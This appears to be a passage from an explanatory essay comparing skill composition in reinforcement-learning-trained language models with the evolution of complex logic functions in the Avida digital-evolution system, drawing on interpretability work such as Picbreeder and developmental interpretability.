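Chains are only one way to combine skills. *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?* (Park, Kaur and Arora, 2025) studied Countdown, where solutions with the same number of operations can have different shapes. For example, (9 − 3) × (2 + 2) = 24 is balanced because the multiplication, which is done last, has two numbers on each side. The solution 8 ÷ (3 − 8 ÷ 3) = 24 is right-heavy because the division done last has one number on its left and three on its right. Left-heavy solutions have more numbers on the left of the last operation than on the right.

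All types of solution were about equally common in the training puzzles, so frequency can't explain which ones the models learned first. During reinforcement learning on puzzles with three and four numbers, models mastered balanced solutions before unbalanced ones, and right-heavy ones were generally the hardest. The table shows the percentage of final answers of each shape that were correct on four-number puzzles. The figures for the 1.5-billion-parameter model come from the end of training, and those for the 7-billion-parameter model come from just before its training rewards began to decline.

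| Shape | Subtraction last, 1.5B model | Subtraction last, 7B model | Division last, 1.5B model | Division last, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Left-heavy | 81 | 84 | 77 | 83 |
| Balanced | 92 | 90 | 88 | 91 |
| Right-heavy | 73 | 86 | 61 | 80 |

Park and colleagues suggest that right-heavy solutions require planning. A model that writes from left to right has to commit to "8 ÷" before writing the complicated part that makes the division work. The difference between left-heavy and right-heavy solutions was much smaller in the larger model, and with subtraction it slightly favoured right-heavy ones. Supervised training produced a different order, so the order doesn't depend only on the puzzles. But the order doesn't show that learning balanced solutions helped the models learn unbalanced ones.

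Another experiment comes closer to testing reuse. The researchers removed every training puzzle based on the form A ÷ B + C, including its four-number extensions. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned to use these forms anyway, starting with the three-number version. It could already write such expressions before reinforcement learning, but it very rarely did so for the puzzles that needed them. Practice with other forms apparently taught it when to use these.

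The models were trained on puzzles with at most four numbers, but they also solved 68% to 75% of five-number puzzles and 41% to 45% of six-number puzzles at least once in 32 attempts. The same differences between shapes appeared in the five-number puzzles.

The researchers also looked for this pattern in a 32-billion-parameter model that writes formal mathematical proofs. Right-heavy proofs made up 35% of its supervised training data but 29% of its output on the same problems after reinforcement learning, while balanced proofs rose from 51% to 56%. The researchers had no copy of the model from just before reinforcement learning, so some of this shift may have happened during supervised training.

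## Digital evolution and how far the comparison with training holds

When only complete solutions earn a reward, reinforcement learning has nothing to reinforce until one appears. Charles Darwin saw a similar difficulty for natural selection. An organ as complicated as the eye could hardly appear in one step, and selection could not favour it before it existed. He proposed that such organs evolve gradually, through intermediate forms that are useful in themselves, sometimes for a different purpose. Many of those forms are extinct and left no fossils, so biologists can seldom check every step. Researchers who instead study computer programs that copy themselves and mutate can record every ancestor and rerun evolution under different conditions.

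### Self-copying programs that evolve a logic function

In *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (2003), Lenski, Ofria and colleagues studied digital organisms, which are computer programs that copy themselves, in a system named Avida. Each organism's genome is a circular sequence of instructions, with 26 possible types. Running the genome produces a copy, with occasional errors that change, add or delete an instruction. Every new copy replaces an existing organism, so genomes that copy themselves faster tend to take over the population of 3,600. The ancestor had 50 instructions, of which 15 copied the genome and 35 did nothing.

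Organisms earn extra energy by performing logic functions on 32-bit strings, and this energy lets them run faster. Their only built-in logic operation is NAND. The hardest of the nine rewarded functions is EQU ("equals"), which gives 1 wherever two strings agree and 0 elsewhere. For 1100 and 1010, it gives 1001. EQU takes at least five NAND operations, and the shortest program the researchers wrote for it had 19 instructions. An answer with even one wrong bit earns nothing. A function that needs n NAND operations multiplies the organism's energy by 2ⁿ, so the easiest functions double it and EQU multiplies it by 32.

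The researchers then changed which functions earned energy.

| Functions rewarded | Populations | Populations that evolved EQU |
|---|---|---|
| All nine | 50 | 23 (46%) |
| EQU and all but one or two of the simpler functions | 360 | 124 (34%) |
| EQU only | 50 | 0 |

The middle row combines 36 environments, each leaving out a different one or two of the eight simpler functions. EQU evolved at least once in each environment, so no particular function or pair of functions had to be rewarded for EQU to evolve. The difference between 46% and 34% could be due to chance.

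The populations rewarded only for EQU never evolved it in 50 runs, even though they tried about 21.5 million genomes on average, compared with 12.2 million when all nine functions earned energy. They tried more because their genomes tended to be shorter and quicker to copy. The 50 failures don't rule out a small chance of success, because if each run had a 6% chance of producing EQU, all 50 would still fail about 5% of the time.

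Lenski and colleagues expected critics to say that they had "stacked the deck" by choosing a function that can be built from simpler useful ones. They replied that this is precisely what evolutionary theory requires. That is a fair defence of Darwin, but it limits how far the result extends. The experiment showed what can happen when useful intermediates exist, and did not measure how many complex functions have them.

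### The ancestry of one EQU organism

In one population, the researchers traced the whole line of descent of the genome that was most common at the end. EQU first appeared at step 111, counting only the generations in which an offspring differed from its parent. Of these 111 steps, 45 made the organism reproduce faster, 48 made no difference and 18 made it reproduce more slowly.

The first organism with EQU had 60 instructions. The researchers replaced them one at a time with a blank instruction and found that EQU needed 35 of them. Simpler functions also needed 22 of those 35. Evolution had therefore built EQU largely from parts that were already in use. In *The Evolution of Biological Complexity in Digital Organisms*, Ofria later described this as a general pattern, in which a genome already contains much of the information for a complex trait as part of simpler ones. Some overlap would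 occur anyway, since every logic function needs instructions that read inputs and write outputs.

In the same test, an organism from another population seemed to need only 17 instructions for EQU, fewer than the researchers' own program, because its genome was partly redundant.

The mutation just before EQU appeared was harmful, destroying the organism's ability to perform NAND and cutting its rate of reproduction by more than half. Only two organisms ever had this genome, but the next mutation in the line produced EQU. That mutation also destroyed the ability to perform AND, which had multiplied the organism's energy by 4, so the net gain in energy was eightfold. To test whether EQU depended on the harmful mutation, the researchers reversed it in the first organism with EQU, and EQU disappeared. The step before EQU was harmful in 5 of the 23 populations that evolved EQU, and reversing it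 destroyed EQU in three of those five.

Few studies of neural networks provide all three kinds of evidence that this experiment does. The line of descent shows which functions came first, the changes in rewards test whether EQU depended on them, and the ablations test whether it reused their parts. The evidence for dependence is stronger for the simpler functions as a group than for any one of them. The immediate parents of the first EQU organisms could perform between four and eight of the simpler functions, and each function was missing from at least one parent. But a missing function may have helped earlier. The parent in the lineage above, for example, had only just lost NAND.

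### Complexity without larger rewards

Complex functions can also evolve without larger rewards for harder ones. In *Coevolution Drives the Emergence of Complex Traits and Promotes Evolvability* (2014), Zaman, Meyer and colleagues removed these rewards from Avida and added parasites. A host could get the resources it needed by performing any one of the nine functions, but a parasite that performed any of the same functions as the host could infect it and take 80% of its computing time. EQU evolved in 17 of 50 host populations with parasites and in none of 50 without them.

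Hosts couldn't escape parasites by switching back and forth between two easy functions, because parasites often kept four or five functions, including ones that few hosts still used. Hosts therefore had to find new functions, which were usually harder. In another version of the experiment, the researchers kept only a single mutant at each round, so parasites gained little from keeping old functions. The hosts then became no more complex than hosts without parasites.

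The parasites thus created a curriculum that no one had designed. This curriculum worked fully only when the parasites could evolve in response to the hosts. When the researchers replayed a changing parasite population recorded in an earlier run, the hosts became more complex than they did without parasites, but less complex than with parasites that could evolve. The result is consistent with the 2003 experiment, because every intermediate function still allowed a host to reproduce.

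Complexity rose slightly even without parasites. All the hosts started with the simplest function, and any that lost it without gaining another couldn't reproduce, so random changes could only make them more complex. The biologist Stephen Jay Gould called this kind of process a drunkard's walk. A drunk staggering at random outside a pub eventually reaches the kerb because the pub wall blocks the other direction.

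Parts can even come to depend on one another without any benefit to the organism, according to constructive neutral evolution, a theory Arlin Stoltzfus proposed in 1999. Suppose protein A works by itself but happens to bind to protein B. A mutation damages A, but the link to B compensates, so the organism is no worse off and the mutation can spread by chance. Now the organism needs both proteins. Mutations that damage A further are more likely than mutations that repair it, so the dependence tends to become permanent.

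A biologist who removed B would find it essential, even though it had never helped the organism do anything new. Similarly, an ablation of a trained network might show that one part depends on another even if the second was never a stepping stone to the first. Nearly half the steps leading to EQU in the Avida lineage were neutral, so such dependence had many chances to develop. But neutral change alone doesn't explain how EQU evolved, because EQU never appeared when the simpler functions were not rewarded.

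### Evolution and embryology as models of training

In *Interpretability Creationism* (The Gradient, 2023), Naomi Saphra argues for an evolutionary view of neural networks. The title is her term for explaining a trained network without looking at how it developed. Some structures in a network may have lost their function, like the human tailbone. Others may have been necessary for a later structure to develop, as light sensing was for complex eyes. Still others may be side effects that never had a function. It is often hard to tell from the finished network which explanation is right, so she recommends repeating any analysis at several checkpoints. She adds that causal claims also require experiments, and that gradient descent is "not literally biological evolution".

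In the same year, *Towards Developmental Interpretability* (Hoogland, Gietelink Oldenziel and colleagues, 2023) proposed a research programme modelled on the study of embryos. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledged that Saphra had suggested much the same thing, and they didn't argue against her comparison with evolution. They planned to explain a network's structure one phase change at a time. They warned that this would fail if most structures formed gradually, if phase changes were too frequent to sort through or involved most of the network, or if the resulting structures couldn't be fitted together. When Hoogland and colleagues later divided the training of a small language model into stages, they also drew on mathematical theories of biological development.

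The comparison with an embryo fits because a network develops through similar stages in different training runs. Wang and colleagues use the term "body plan" for the organisation that their four copies of that small model shared, even though the copies used different attention heads for induction. Evolution in Avida was much less regular: EQU first appeared anywhere between step 51 and step 721.

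However, an embryo follows genetic instructions that evolution has already shaped, so its early stages exist partly because of what they lead to. A network usually starts from random parameters, and gradient descent, like natural selection, doesn't favour a feature for its future usefulness. Evolution is therefore a closer comparison than embryonic development for how stepping stones arise.

### Objectives that mislead a search

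A search that always moves towards its goal can miss the intermediate steps needed to reach it. In a maze, a robot rewarded for getting closer to the exit may get stuck in a dead end beside it if the correct route first leads away. Joel Lehman and Kenneth Stanley, who study evolutionary algorithms, developed novelty search, which instead rewards behaviour for being different from what the search has already produced. Rewarding only EQU created a different problem. Because partial answers earned nothing, populations had no direction to follow, rather than a misleading one.

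Lehman and Stanley have since applied their argument to the internal structure of neural networks in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (2025), written with Kumar, Clune and colleagues. The paper's evidence comes mainly from Picbreeder, a website where people bred images. A small network produced each image by calculating the colour of every point from its position. Users saw 15 images, chose one or more as parents, and received a new set of mutated offspring. They had no fixed target, so a user whose picture of an egg began to look like a teapot could start breeding teapots.

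One line of evolved images led to a skull. Its ancestors became symmetrical, then face-like, long before any looked like a skull. Kumar and colleagues used gradient descent to train another network to draw the same skull, and its image looked identical. In the evolved network, the two sides of the skull came mostly from the same computation, and some individual weights controlled meaningful features such as the height of the mouth. In the trained network, symmetry appeared only in the final layer, and changing any single weight distorted the image.

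They suggest that the order of development caused much of this difference, because the skull inherited symmetry from its ancestors. But the Picbreeder network was also produced by mutation and selection rather than gradient descent, its human users may have preferred symmetrical images, and it started small and grew. An earlier experiment by Woolley and Stanley helps separate out the effect of mutation and selection. They used the same kind of evolution to aim directly at Picbreeder images and got networks with more neurons and connections than the originals, so evolution doesn't always produce compact networks. To test the effect of order, researchers could use gradient descent to train a network on the skull's ancestors one after another.

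Gradient descent did reproduce the skull image without stepping stones once the researchers had converted the evolved network into a standard layered one. It failed on the original, irregular architecture. In this case, aiming directly at the goal affected how the network was organised more than whether it could learn the task.

Kumar and colleagues suspect that language models have similar problems because they learn arithmetic and calculus at the same time. A model might develop separate arithmetic for calculus before its general arithmetic is good enough to reuse. They report that GPT-3 correctly added 3 pencils, 2 pens and 4 erasers in all three trials, but got the same sum wrong every time with chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 doesn't make this mistake. The example suggests that GPT-3 didn't apply one general method of addition, but it doesn't show that the order of learning was the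 cause.

### Gradients and random mutations

*Analogies between Biology and Deep Learning* advises taking such comparisons "with a big grain of salt", though experiments can test some of them. The most obvious difference is that mutations are random, while gradient descent calculates which changes will help. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) considers whether gradient descent can still count as a form of selection despite this difference, and compares gradient descent to selective breeding, where people influence which variations appear.

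Evolution and gradient descent differ in how much they need intermediate steps that are useful in themselves. Half of a useful change usually doesn't help an organism reproduce, so it spreads only by luck. Gradient descent can follow a slope too slight to affect the test score, as it does when a network learns parity. Networks may therefore cross gaps that would stop an evolving population. But a mutation can replace a whole instruction at once, while a gradient step makes only small changes.

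Evolution also has plateaus. Crutchfield and van Nimwegen (1999), in *The Evolutionary Unfolding of Complexity*, analysed populations that stay the same for long periods and then change suddenly. Their fitness curves resemble the training curves of neural networks, but the causes can differ. A population may stay on a plateau until a rare mutation occurs, while a network learning parity makes steady progress throughout the plateau.

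Evolution and gradient descent nevertheless performed about equally well on average in *Evolutionary chemical learning in dimerization networks* (2025), which compares them on simulated networks of molecules that bind in pairs and together classify inputs. Most of gradient descent's solutions kept the same five strong links.

The main Avida result closely resembles the finding that networks trained on 16-bit parity learned it only when they also practised its four-bit parts. Reinforcement learning from final answers is even more like Avida, because it rewards whichever of the model's random variations succeed.

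### Populations and separate rewards

A population can explore many mutations at once. When a harmful mutation appeared in the Avida lineage, thousands of other organisms were unaffected, so it did little damage to the population. Standard training changes a single network, so there are no other copies to continue from if a change is harmful.

*Evolutionary Developmental Biology Can Serve as the Conceptual Foundation* (2025) suggests that a large network contains something like a population. The network's random starting parameters include many patterns that could be slightly useful, and gradient descent strengthens some and weakens others. The experimental evidence for this idea is mixed. Networks learned induction faster with extra attention heads, but widening a network eventually stopped helping it learn parity.

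A network also has an advantage over Avida's organisms, which reproduce asexually. If two organisms evolve different useful functions, their descendants can't combine them, so one lineage has to evolve both. In a network, each gradient step can improve several skills at once, and the skills all share the same parameters, although they may interfere with each other.

Avida rewards each function separately, while a language model in pretraining has only one loss, but each skill lowers that loss on text that requires it. Pretraining is therefore more like the Avida environment that rewarded all nine functions than the one that rewarded only EQU. Theoretical work on label hierarchies and staircase functions also supports the idea that separate signals for simpler parts can make a hard function learnable. However, Avida gave larger rewards for harder functions, whereas in pretraining a skill that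 few texts require does little to lower the loss, no matter how difficult it is.

In both digital evolution and neural network training, a change that helps overall can damage an existing skill. Of the 23 mutations that first produced EQU, 20 destroyed at least one simpler function. Language models became worse at predicting "Potter" after "Mrs" when they learned induction.

### Going downhill and leaving structure behind

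The harmful mutations before EQU suggest that populations sometimes have to lose fitness before they can gain more. Covert, Lenski and colleagues (2013) tested this in Avida by preventing harmful mutations, in *Experiments on the role of deleterious mutations as stepping stones*. These populations ended up less fit than populations that evolved normally, where some harmful mutations had led to better genomes. In his account of the work, Covert explains that such events are extremely rare, but that evolution can stall for very long periods without them.

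In neural networks, this parallel is still only an analogy. A drop in fitness corresponds to a rise in the loss. Gradient descent never raises the loss if the gradients are exact and the steps are small enough. With ordinary batches of examples, the overall loss often rises slightly for a while, but this doesn't show that the rises are useful. To run a test like Covert's, researchers would reject every update that raised the loss on a large sample, then check whether the network still learned the hard skills. Some networks, such as the tree tensor networks that Furman and colleagues studied, might not need these temporary rises in the loss.

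Researchers have tested the idea of leftover structure more directly. In the Quanta Magazine interview *To Understand AI, Watch How It Evolves* (2025), Saphra describes neurons in image classifiers that respond strongly to only one class, such as cats. The networks performed better when researchers prevented these neurons from forming during training, even though the neurons look essential. In BERT, the effects of grammatical attention depended on when it formed.

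These experiments show that a prominent structure can be unnecessary or even harmful, but not that it was once useful, as a vestigial organ was. To test for that in the image classifiers, researchers would have to remove the selective neurons at different points in training and check whether only early removal slows learning. If early removal also delayed a later skill, that would be evidence that the neurons had been a stepping stone to it before they became useless.
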